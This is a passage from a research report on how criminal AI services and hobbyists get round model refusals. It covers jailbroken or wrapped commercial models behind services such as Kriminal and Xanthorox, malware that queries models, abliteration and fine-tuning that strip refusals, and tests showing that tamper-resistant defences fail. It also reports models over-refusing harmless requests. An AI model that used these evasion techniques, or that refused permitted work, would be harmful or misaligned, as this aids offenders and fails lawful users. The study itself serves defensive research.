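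Forty-one of the 52 services offered several models, and 37 (71%) also offered censored or closed ones. For example, the role-play service Muah.AI disguised two small Dolphin derivatives under made-up names, one made from a Mistral model and the other from Llama 3. Customers on its more expensive plans could also use GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

The most common uncensored model was MythoMax, a role-play model that 18 applications used. Ten used a larger model called lzlv, and six used a Dolphin version of Mixtral. All three were released in 2023, and MythoMax and lzlv are both derived from Llama 2. In 2025, application builders were still using these roughly two-year-old derivatives, even though Hugging Face had many newer ones. If this is typical, stronger safeguards on a developer's next model may not affect these services for years.

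The clearest cases of operators fine-tuning the models behind their own services are WhiteRabbitNeo, which offers hacking help, and DreamGen, which writes stories. Both published their uncensored models on Hugging Face. It is debatable whether either counts as a criminal service. WhiteRabbitNeo markets itself to security teams, although Cisco Talos describes it as popular with cybercriminals.

The web applications are mostly evidence about erotic role-play, as the opening section explained. They also come from a search for uncensored open models, which partly explains the high share of open backends. About half of the 52 applications were violating the licence of a model they used.

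### Services that claim a model of their own

By late 2025, several sellers claimed to have something better than a jailbreak. Xanthorox cost $300 a month and supposedly ran an uncensored model on its operator's own machines. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* (Ciancaglini and Sancho, January 2026), published by the security company Trend Micro, reports strong signs that Xanthorox instead passed requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google, by a route that disguised their destination. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* likewise says that Xanthorox relied on jailbroken commercial services. Unlike outside researchers, Google can check such a claim against its own records.

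Ciancaglini and Sancho call Xanthorox a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini, whereas Google describes a jailbreak. Both could be true, because some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its weights. Ciancaglini and Sancho add that the uncensored models available on Hugging Face were all less powerful.

KawaiiGPT, which appeared in July 2025, is free, and its operator reported more than 500 registered users. Ciancaglini and Sancho report that the program forwards requests to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2, although the operator presents it as a custom-built model. Unit 42 classes it among purpose-built malicious models but doesn't vouch for the operator's claim. The weights of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 are public, so the service uses open-weight models without its operator having to download or alter them.

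Another seller began promoting "WormGPT 4" in September 2025 at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. In Unit 42's test, it produced a working script for encrypting a victim's files. The developers won't say whether they fine-tuned a model or jailbroke one, and Unit 42 did not identify the underlying model.

Ciancaglini and Sancho found no homegrown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. They think this is because of cost, since a seller can exploit a model that a legitimate company has already spent billions on. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a more mixed market of jailbreaks, wrappers around commercial services, fine-tuned open-weight models and repackaged interfaces. Neither report gives the number of services of each kind, so we can't tell from them how common fine-tuning is.

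### Kriminal and Luciferus

Kriminal is sold on the open web for $12.99 to $99 a month. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August 2026, shows that it runs on other companies' APIs, although it is advertised as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown's researchers read the code that Kriminal's site sends to every visitor's browser. The code lists Kriminal's suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators top up their credit, and labels Grok as the main engine for all chats.

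The same code shows that Kriminal sends some specialised tasks to Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Kriminal also offers Claude for long documents, although the code doesn't show how the operators access it. Kriminal adds the same block of instructions to every request to get round the models' refusals.

This is the best-documented attribution in this section, because the operators needed an accurate list to run their business. ThreatDown also asked the chatbot what model it was, and it answered Grok 4. The code lists only versions of Grok 3, so the answer was right about the company but possibly wrong about the model. ThreatDown calls such answers "suggestive, not evidence". The attribution of keanu's WormGPT to Grok needs the same caution, because it rests mainly on what the chatbot said.

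Kriminal may be small. Its homepage claimed about 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight per user, and its operators had an incentive to exaggerate.

Luciferus is the most recent case and one of the least certain. Sophos, a security company, spotted its advertisement on the Exploit forum on 24 August 2026. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, according to *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026). Sophos could not verify this and assessed "with low confidence" that the service is built on Qwen. It appears to run on a local uncensored model, so the seller would not need to find a new jailbreak each time a company like OpenAI blocks the old one.

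Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and it supplied the code, which Sophos did not run. This shows that the service complies with criminal requests, but not whether the seller fine-tuned Qwen, downloaded a derivative or wrote a system prompt. The price is also unclear, since it starts at $35 a month in the forum advertisement and $22 on the website.

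### Malware that calls a model

A few pieces of malware send requests to an AI model while they run, usually to generate code for the next step of the attack. The model they use is easier to identify than the one behind a chatbot, because the malware has to contain the model's address or name.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that malware called LameHug had reached Ukrainian government agencies. LameHug used an AI model to write code for finding and stealing information from the infected computer. The model was a version of Qwen made for programming. The attackers had not altered it, and LameHug used it through Hugging Face. The Ukrainian team attributed the attack with "moderate" confidence to APT28, a hacking group linked to the Russian military.

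A month later the security company ESET announced PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model to write new code for each infection and appeared to be the first of its kind. Researchers at New York University had built it as an academic demonstration, so it shows what is technically possible but should not count as a crime.

The other known examples used closed models. Ciancaglini and Sancho list MalTerminal, which used an OpenAI model, PROMPTFLUX, which used Gemini, and QUIETVAULT, which used Gemini or Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group adds HONESTCUE, which requests code from Gemini that downloads and runs a second piece of malware. The May 2026 edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and carries out the taps and swipes that Gemini returns. Excluding PromptLock,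 one of the six known examples used an open model.

If malware relies on a model hosted by a company, the company can disable it by revoking its access key once it discovers the attack. Running an open model on the victim's computer avoids this risk, but Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that it requires downloading more than 10 gigabytes, which someone is likely to notice. LameHug avoided the download by using a hosted copy of an open model, but this meant its access could still be revoked.

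Refusal training may not help much here, whoever made the model. Google notes that HONESTCUE's request would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know that malware had sent it. The request is for an ordinary piece of code, so even a stricter model would have little reason to refuse.

### State-linked groups and hidden access

Accounts of state-linked hacking also involve closed models. Google's two 2026 reports describe groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using Gemini for research, phishing and programming. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a group with suspected ties to China had used Claude in an espionage campaign. These companies can see what happens on their own services, but nobody has a comparable view of Qwen running on a private server, so their reports can't show how often the same groups use open models.

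In one case in the May report, Google found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. Based on the style of the code, Google had high confidence that they had used AI to find and exploit the flaw. It did not think the model was Gemini and did not name another, so the model could have been open or closed.

Other offenders skip criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and buy access to ordinary ones. Sophos found a seller offering access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and Rapid7 considers stolen AI accounts an overlooked part of the market. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes automated systems that register accounts in bulk and switch to new ones as the free trials run out. Buyers may still have to get past the models' refusals.

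### Sorting the cases

The table covers the named chatbots that investigators used or examined. It leaves out the web applications, most of which used ready-made derivatives, and the two services that were only jailbreak prompts.

| Backend | Services | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open model that the seller says he fine-tuned | First WormGPT (GPT-J) | The seller's word |
| Open model with instructions wrapped around it | Xzin0vich's WormGPT (Mixtral) | Leaked instructions |
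| Ready-made derivative of an open model | FreedomGPT (Llama 2) | Public code, supported by a classifier |
| Resold access to closed models | WolfGPT, Evil-GPT | Source code |
| | BadGPT, XXXGPT, EscapeGPT, DarkGPT | Traffic, hosting pages, the services' own claims or a classifier |
| | Keanu's WormGPT | The chatbot's answers and leaked instructions |
| | Xanthorox | Separate findings by Trend Micro and Google |
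| | Kriminal, which also uses hosted open models | The site's own code |
| Hosted access to both open and closed models | KawaiiGPT | Trend Micro's findings |
| Possibly an open model, alteration unknown | Luciferus (Qwen) | A low-confidence assessment |
| Undisclosed | WormGPT 4 | None |

Nine of these services ran mainly on closed models, four ran on open ones if Luciferus is included, and KawaiiGPT used both. No investigator has confirmed that any of the sellers fine-tuned a model, but there are three possible cases. Morais said he had done it, Simonovich thinks xzin0vich probably did, and Ciancaglini and Sancho think the seller of Xanthorox, whose model was closed, probably did too. Luciferus could be a fourth, because its seller offers to train private models on customers' data, but an offer from an anonymous seller is weak evidence.

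Sellers have a commercial reason to lie about which model their service runs on. A customer who learned that Kriminal was Grok with some added instructions might write the instructions himself. Sellers mostly lie by claiming to have an original model, so a claim of fine-tuning deserves more suspicion than an admission that the service is a wrapper.

The two-to-one majority for closed models is much less certain, partly because a service that rents a closed model is easier to expose. It sends traffic to a known company, keeps an account there and may stop working when the company acts. Researchers might never notice a competent criminal who runs an altered model on his own hardware and sells to a few people he trusts. Six of the nine closed cases also come from a single study of the market in 2023, when open models were much weaker.

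The open backends that investigators found were GPT-J, Llama 2, Mixtral and perhaps Qwen. All were well-known models, and Llama 2 and Qwen led the open market at different times, much as they did in the hub records. But four cases are far too few to calculate an over-representation ratio, and they can't show whether any seller passed over a safer model.

A criminal service can use an open model without anyone removing the model's refusals. Kriminal gave its own instructions to unaltered copies of Llama and Mistral models, and xzin0vich may have done the same with Mixtral. For sellers like these, how easily written instructions get past a model's refusals matters more than how hard those refusals are to remove from the weights.

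## Refusal training and the cost of undoing it

Altering a model's weights removes its refusals for everyone who downloads the altered version, whereas a jailbreak prompt has to get past them in every conversation. The alteration takes few resources because refusal training makes only a shallow change to the model and mostly leaves its knowledge intact. Refusals are not reliably harder to remove from newer models, and over-cautious models may give lawful users a reason to want uncensored versions.

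### Why refusals come off

By the time refusal training starts, a model has already learned from its pretraining text how malware works and how fraudsters write. Refusal training teaches it to refuse some requests but leaves that knowledge in place. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several findings that support this. One group of researchers found that a model trained with a common method kept its ability to produce toxic text and learned to bypass that ability. Another group estimated that about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety.

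In the best-known study, Arditi and colleagues examined 13 chat models in 2024. A model represents each request internally as long lists of numbers, each of which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for harmful requests differed from those for harmless ones in a consistent direction. The models refused harmless requests when the researchers pushed the points in that direction. Blocking the direction made the models answer harmful requests and left most of their other behaviour unchanged. Abliteration makes that block permanent by editing the model's weights.

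Researchers still disagree about whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal. Some have found several directions that control refusal, while others found that different directions had almost the same effect. Evidence also suggests that models encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. An edited model may therefore still represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway.

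Removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything new, so an offender gets only the help the parent model could already have given. In one study that Young cites, an edit raised compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### Starting from the pretrained checkpoint

A pretrained checkpoint has no refusals to remove, but a modifier who starts from one still has to teach it to follow instructions, and chooses the examples for doing so. Lin and colleagues identified 161 datasets with refusals and other ethical content removed, and linked them to 183 uncensored models. One of their examples, Nous-Capybara, combines Mistral's 7-billion-parameter checkpoint with three such datasets.

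If a developer publishes the pretrained checkpoint as well as the finished model, refusal training protects only the finished model. But the checkpoint also lacks everything else the developer taught the model after pretraining. In 2023 that was largely the ability to hold a conversation, which hobbyists could imitate with a modest set of examples. Developers now use this later training to teach much of a model's reasoning and its ability to work as an agent, which are harder to reproduce. Editing the finished model mostly preserves these skills.

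Modifiers seem to have moved towards editing. In the July 2025 collection that Lin and colleagues analysed, 1,620 uncensored models came from training or fine-tuning and only 548 from abliteration. By May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report carried by WYSU. Abliterated models now outnumber those whose safeguards people removed in other ways. Abliteration was automated between the July 2025 and May 2026 counts, which probably explains more of this change than the drawbacks of checkpoints do.

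Withholding the pretrained checkpoint may not help for long. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025 without their pretrained checkpoints. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* reports that less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also works at Meta, posted a version of the smaller model that he had returned to something like its pretrained state. This version no longer reasoned before answering and answered more freely, so it gave anyone who wanted one a less restricted starting point.

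### Before and after

Lin and colleagues also used their 55 harmful questions to measure how much removing refusals changes a model. For each main method of removal, they compared 12 uncensored models with their parent models.

Abliterated models answered 68% of the questions, compared with 12.5% for their parent models. Fine-tuning raised the share from 20.6% to 77.6%. Merging made little difference (62.5% before and 65.8% after) because the parent models already answered most of the questions, so people who merge models are mostly reusing models that already lack safeguards rather than removing safeguards themselves.

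The researchers counted a question as answered if the reply contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, so a nonsensical reply would also have counted. To check, they had GPT-4o score how harmful each reply was, from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.5 to 4.3 after abliteration and from 1.7 to 4.4 after fine-tuning, so most of the new answers had real content. The difference between the two methods means little, since each sample had only a dozen models and the two samples came from different parent models.

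The altered models still declined a fair number of requests, depending on the subject. Overall, the uncensored models in the test answered 89% of questions about malware and 79% about fraud, but only 40% about adult content. The low figure for adult content is odd, because developers advertise many of these models for erotic role-play.

### Newer models are not reliably harder

The figures from Lin and colleagues describe models from 2025 and earlier. Developers have had time to improve their refusal training since then, and the creator of one recent removal method claimed that older methods increasingly fail on new models. Young tested this claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family.

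Young edited every model with at least three methods that work on particular directions, as in the research by Arditi and colleagues. He also used the recent method, which searches for any change that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, rather than working on particular directions. He gave every method the same number of attempts and the same limit on how far the edited model could drift from the original. He then tested each model on 972 harmful prompts, and an automatic judge counted the refusals.

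A positive change in the table means the newer model kept more of its refusals than the older one did after the same kind of edit. The last column is based on the most successful of Young's main edits for each model.

| Older and newer model | Refusals before editing | Change, direction-based methods (average) | Change, recent method | Fewest refusals left by any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8%, 89.9% | +10.7 points | +34.4 points | 3.9%, 14.0% |
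| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3%, 89.3% | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2%, 84.1% | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6%, 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7%, 73.6% | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1%, 88.5% | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7%, 18.0% |

The results range from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 37 with the direction-based methods, and from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 34 with the recent method. The OLMo pair fits the claim well, since the older methods worked much less well on the newer model and the recent one worked about equally well on both. But in the larger Qwen pair, the recent method lost more of its effect than the older ones did.

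Most of these differences could be chance. Young edited each of the eight larger models only once with each method. When he repeated the edits on the two small Qwen models from a different random starting point, the share of refusals that remained typically changed by 9 points, and by as much as 25. The 14-point rise under the recent method disappeared. Young estimated the effect of this randomness on the larger models in two ways, and only the 37-point rise for OLMo stood out under both.

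Gemma's average rise under the direction-based methods came entirely from 200 malicious-code prompts that Young compiled himself. On the public prompt sets, the newer Gemma kept fewer refusals than the older one. No human checked the automatic judge's decisions.

The last column matters most to someone modifying a model, because they can try several methods and keep the best result. Even the most resistant model in the study, the older Gemma-2-27B, went from refusing 88.3% of the harmful prompts to refusing 26.6% after the most effective edit. A single failed attempt can be misleading, as with Gemma-4-31B, where one direction-based method left refusals intact but the recent method removed nearly all of them.

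Young also tested eight uncensored versions that hobbyists had published, and four of them refused less than his own best version of the same model. One derivative of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14% for his best version. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. The refusal rates of his own versions therefore understate how completely someone determined can remove refusals.

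Removal also took little computing and did little harm to quality. Finding a good edit for one of the larger models on a single data-centre graphics chip took a median of 18 minutes with the direction-based methods and 81 minutes with the recent method. Average scores on five tests of ability changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points in the main experiments. The hobbyists' four best versions scored within a point of the models they were made from.

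The results for the two Mistral models are the most discouraging for developers. Before editing, the newer one refused 18 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than its predecessor, but the most effective edits left both refusing about 4%. Mistral had made its model stricter without making its refusals harder to remove. Some researchers design training to survive tampering, but ordinary refusal training is not designed for that.

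### The one model nobody had uncensored

Young also found existing uncensored versions, made by third parties, of nine of his ten models. He found none of OLMo-2-32B, which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group, released in March 2025. Young's own results make it unlikely that good safeguards deterred people from modifying that model.

One direction-based edit cut the model's refusals from 83.2% to 3.6%, the lowest figure for any of the five older models. The same edit left its successor, Olmo-3.1-32B, refusing 65% of the prompts. Yet the successor has a public uncensored version and the older model does not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if resistance to editing decided which models people uncensor.

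Low popularity is a better explanation. The institute publishes OLMo's training data, which makes the model especially useful to researchers, but someone who just wants an uncensored chatbot of that size can use Qwen or Gemma. This is an inference, because Young gives no download figures for OLMo. Timing may also have mattered. Olmo-3.1-32B came out in December 2025, a month after removal became automatic, when modifiers were producing new versions much faster than before. OLMo-2-32B was nine months old by then, and modifiers had newer models to work on.

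The developer's safety training plays little part in either explanation, although a single model can't settle the question. OLMo-2-32B is also no longer an exception, because Young published five uncensored versions of it so that others could check his work and test defences. Anyone who downloads them has to log in and share contact details with him, but approval is automatic.

### When removal became automatic

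The automation of refusal removal provides a rough test of how much the difficulty of removal matters, because it sharply reduced the skill needed without changing the safeguards in existing models. Before November 2025, removing refusals required working knowledge of a model's internals. Then a free program reduced the job to a single command.

10a Labs counted about 89 new original uncensored models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people and groups who had produced at least one grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. About 49% of those who used the program published only one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning.

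Lack of skill had evidently been holding some modifiers back. But the program may not account for the whole increase. It produced 54% of the new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month that modifiers made in other ways or without naming their method, still well above the old average of 89. Some uploaders probably used the program without saying so, since 21% of the originals 10a Labs found don't indicate how they were made.

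Easy removal of refusals also makes the choice of parent model less important. One account used the program on 72 model families in 79 days, so modifiers have little reason to avoid a model because its refusals are hard to remove. If they had been avoiding particular families for that reason, automation should have brought those families back into use. In the hub records, the split between Chinese and Western parent models barely changed, but that measure is too coarse to detect a shift from one Western family to another.

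According to 10a Labs, developers created about 30 applications that used uncensored models on GitHub each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began to speed up in mid-2025, several months before the program came out. 10a Labs links the growth to the spread of Ollama, which made finished models easier to install.

This is unsurprising, because application builders usually download ready-made derivatives, and automation saved them no work. It gave them more models to choose from, but they already had plenty. However, the data end in early March 2026 and would not show a delayed effect on applications.

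A safeguard that again made it expensive to remove refusal training would probably reduce the number of uncensored models much more than the number of applications built on them, unless it stopped nearly everyone who makes such models.

### Refusals that annoy lawful users

Strict refusals could even increase the supply of uncensored models. When refusals frustrate lawful users, someone may release an altered version for them, and offenders can download it too.

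The usual example is the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. It became notorious for refusing harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Röttger and colleagues published XSTest the same year to measure this kind of mistake. Its prompts include safe questions that sound dangerous.

Uncensored derivatives of Llama 2 became popular, and some role-play services were still using them two years later. But the chat version's excessive caution may have had little to do with their popularity. Lin and colleagues suggest that people adopted Llama 2 for its strong performance and relatively permissive licence. Meta had also published the pretrained checkpoint, so anyone annoyed by the chat version could start from that instead.

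People alter permissive models too. Mistral-Small-2409 refused only 56% of Young's harmful prompts, the lowest share of the ten original models, and other people have still published uncensored versions of it.

The evidence is better that removing refusals gives frustrated lawful users what they want. Young also tested his edited models on 350 harmless prompts, and wrongful refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 main versions. A novelist or security tester who downloads an uncensored derivative will usually get fewer wrongful refusals.

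More recent models have drawn the same complaint. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) described safety as "foundational to our approach to open models". Soon afterwards, the blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that many users were complaining about obtrusive safety mechanisms. The version that Morris posted shows how quickly a less restricted alternative can appear. It is weak evidence that annoyance was the motive, though, because he also removed the model's reasoning, which someone merely tired of refusals would have wanted to keep.

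The commercial appeal is clearer with GLM-5.3. A startup called Abliteration launched an altered version at the end of August 2026, within a month of the original's release, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The company markets it for offensive hacking, agent testing and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The company says the model keeps the original's reasoning and programming skills but will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. In October the company launched a cheaper version (Wright, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, 2026).

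商傳媒 describes the startup's intended customers as developers who are unhappy with the excessive caution of mainstream models such as Anthropic's Fable 5. This complicates the idea that a developer prompts people to remove its model's refusals by making that model too cautious. Fable 5 is closed, so these customers cannot alter it, and the startup offers them an altered version of Zhipu's open model, GLM-5.3, instead. The startup would still have had these customers if Zhipu had judged every refusal in GLM-5.3 perfectly.

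The known dates show how little time a developer has before an altered version appears.

| Model | Released | Uncensored or less restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | Less than two weeks later |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Altered copies within days, a commercial version within a month |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | By early November 2026, possibly much sooner |
| OLMo-2-32B | March 2025 | None from a third party by November 2026 |

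These dates do not show that over-cautious models attract modifiers sooner. The first three were all prominent releases, and the complaints about gpt-oss can't be separated from the attention any new OpenAI model receives. A proper test would compare how often each parent model refuses harmless requests with how many uncensored derivatives it has relative to its popularity, and no one appears to have done this.

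Reducing wrongful refusals would still be a sensible precaution for developers. It would give novelists and security testers less reason to look for an uncensored version, although it wouldn't satisfy people who want erotica or malware.

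## Training meant to survive tampering

If tamper-resistant training worked, removing a model's refusals would be harder or would ruin the model, and modifiers might pick a different parent model. So far, most such defences have failed when other researchers tested them. Several designs from 2026 resist abliteration well in their inventors' own tests, but no outside group appears to have checked them. There is also no evidence yet on how modifiers would respond if a popular model used such a defence.

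### What counts as tamper-resistant

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe a contest between a developer and an attacker with a limited budget. The attacker can change any of the weights but won't spend a large share of what the model cost to pretrain, because for that much he could train his own model without safeguards. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if the model still behaves safely after a broad range of strong attacks within that budget.

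The developer also has to keep the model useful, which rules out extreme defences such as overwriting the weights with random numbers. Lawful users must still be able to fine-tune the model, but even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. A good defence would protect a hospital from weakening them by accident as well as hinder someone who does it on purpose.

Researchers usually measure a fine-tuning attack in steps, in each of which the attacker adjusts the model's weights slightly by training it on a small batch of examples. A handful of steps undoes ordinary refusal training.

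### Four designs

One approach is to train against simulated attacks. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, checks how harmful the copy is, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), is the best-known example. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the simulated attacks.

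Other defences disrupt a model's internal representations of harmful material. RepNoise (Rosati and colleagues, 2024) pushes those representations towards random noise so that an attacker has less to recover. A method called circuit breakers diverts them from the patterns that would lead to a harmful answer. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has the related aim of stopping a released model from later learning a chosen ability.

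A developer can also try to make tampering damage the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested several defences, including SEAM, which arranges the weights so that any change that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. In theory, this suits cases where one modifier supplies thousands of users, because every copy would carry the damage.

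The remaining designs are meant to resist abliteration, which works only if the attacker can find the direction that controls refusal. Some train the model to keep refusing while that direction is blocked, so that refusal depends on more of the network. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) instead adds a false signal for the attacker to find. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) and *Fool's Gold* (2026) also rely on deception.

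### The objective behind TAR

TAR begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. It then searches for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ_TR × E[ L_TR(attack(θ), D_TR) ] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ, D_retain)

The first term is large if the model becomes harmful after an attack. The second is large if the model has lost useful skills.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights, which the developer is adjusting |
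| attack(θ) | The weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them |
| E | The average over a set of simulated attacks |
| D_TR | Examples of the harmful material or requests |
| L_TR | A score for how badly the safeguard has failed on those examples after the attack |
| D_retain | Examples of harmless text |
| L_retain | A score for how much the model has lost on harmless text |
| λ_TR, λ_retain | How much weight the developer gives to each goal |

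The score for lost skills has two parts:

L_retain = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖² ]

x is a piece of harmless text, and E is now the average over such texts. L_LM measures how badly the model predicts each next word. h_θ(x) stands for the numbers inside the model as it reads x, and h_0(x) stands for the same numbers before this stage of training. Penalising the squared distance between them keeps the model processing harmless text much as it did before.

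Minimising the first term exactly would mean working out how each change to the starting weights affects the result of a long attack. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid this by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

They also found that the choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When they chose it to make the attacker's training go as badly as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the simulated attack, and the attacker soon recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible after an attack, and the predictions eventually stayed uncertain throughout the simulated attacks. For refusals, they trained it to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack.

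The method has two weaknesses. The formula averages over only the attacks that the developer thought to simulate, and that average can be low even when one of them works very well.

### Early claims and what happened to them

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, mainly as a way to suppress knowledge relevant to weapons. They used multiple-choice questions on related expert knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, the undefended model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while the score rose back above 60% with each of four other defences. TAR lowered the model's scores on general knowledge outside the restricted subjects by about 11 percentage points on average.

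TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, which matter more to someone choosing a parent model. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the same model with ordinary refusal training.

RepNoise's inventors had reported a stronger result for refusals, with their model still refusing more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

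Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested both defences in December 2024 (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). They started with the inventors' own models, code and attacks, but repeated each attack five times with some randomness in the training. At two of the attack strengths they tried, the most successful run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR's biology safeguard. TAR's inventors had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought the model's score back to only about 45%. In the re-test, the most successful run of each attack brought it to more than 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

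Small changes to the attacks made them succeed more reliably. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had probably seemed strong because the first steps of some attacks changed the weights so sharply that the model stopped working properly. An attack that avoided this early instability got past the defence.

TAR damaged the model's ordinary skills more than the first tests had suggested. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and its score on a programming test fell from 55% to 21%. It often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?". It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful request, from 4% to 19% of the time on one test, perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of the old refusal training.

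Qi and colleagues quote TAR's inventors as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but in the revised paper, which cites the re-test, the inventors claim resistance to hundreds. Across the field, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, add that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse methods meant to make a model unlearn dangerous material.

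### One test for every defence

Researchers had been testing their defences on different models, with different attacks and scores, so their results were hard to compare. In February 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues introduced a common test in *TAMPERBENCH*. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

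For each model and attack, they tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result, excluding any variation that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. Without that limit, the results would have exaggerated the danger. For example, one unrestricted attack on Qwen3-8B cut its knowledge score from 59% to 18%, leaving a model that was compliant but not very useful.

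All 21 models had worst-case harm scores above 0.74. Five were versions of the same Llama 3 model that the inventors of different defences had hardened. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, from 0.88, but its knowledge score before any attack was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. CRL, a successor to circuit breakers, kept the model's knowledge intact, but its worst-case harm score was 0.87, almost the same as with no defence. CRL did help a little against accidental harm. After fine-tuning on harmless data, its average harm score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

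Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences and applied each to three models. Four of them changed the average harm score by no more than 0.04 when the two chat models were deliberately attacked. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general knowledge, but harm scores after an attack were still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two. Some members of the group had worked on two of the defences tested, so bias against the field is unlikely to explain these results.

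The defences did better against a much weaker attack of no more than 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. After the researchers tuned one defence, Booster, against this attack, the harm score for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama 3 model it fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned still had a harm score of at least 0.82. So this kind of training might protect a careless company, but it would do little against someone who wants an uncensored model.

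These tests covered only safeguards based on refusal, and most of the models were small. In preliminary tests, larger models were no safer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.93.

### Defences against fine-tuning meet abliteration

TAR and SEAM are both designed for attackers who fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues pointed out in May 2026 that an attacker may not need to, because the model already has the harmful knowledge and only has to be stopped from refusing. They applied both defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then tried abliteration. The table gives the share of harmful requests in each of three standard sets that succeeded before and after abliteration.

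| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training only | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

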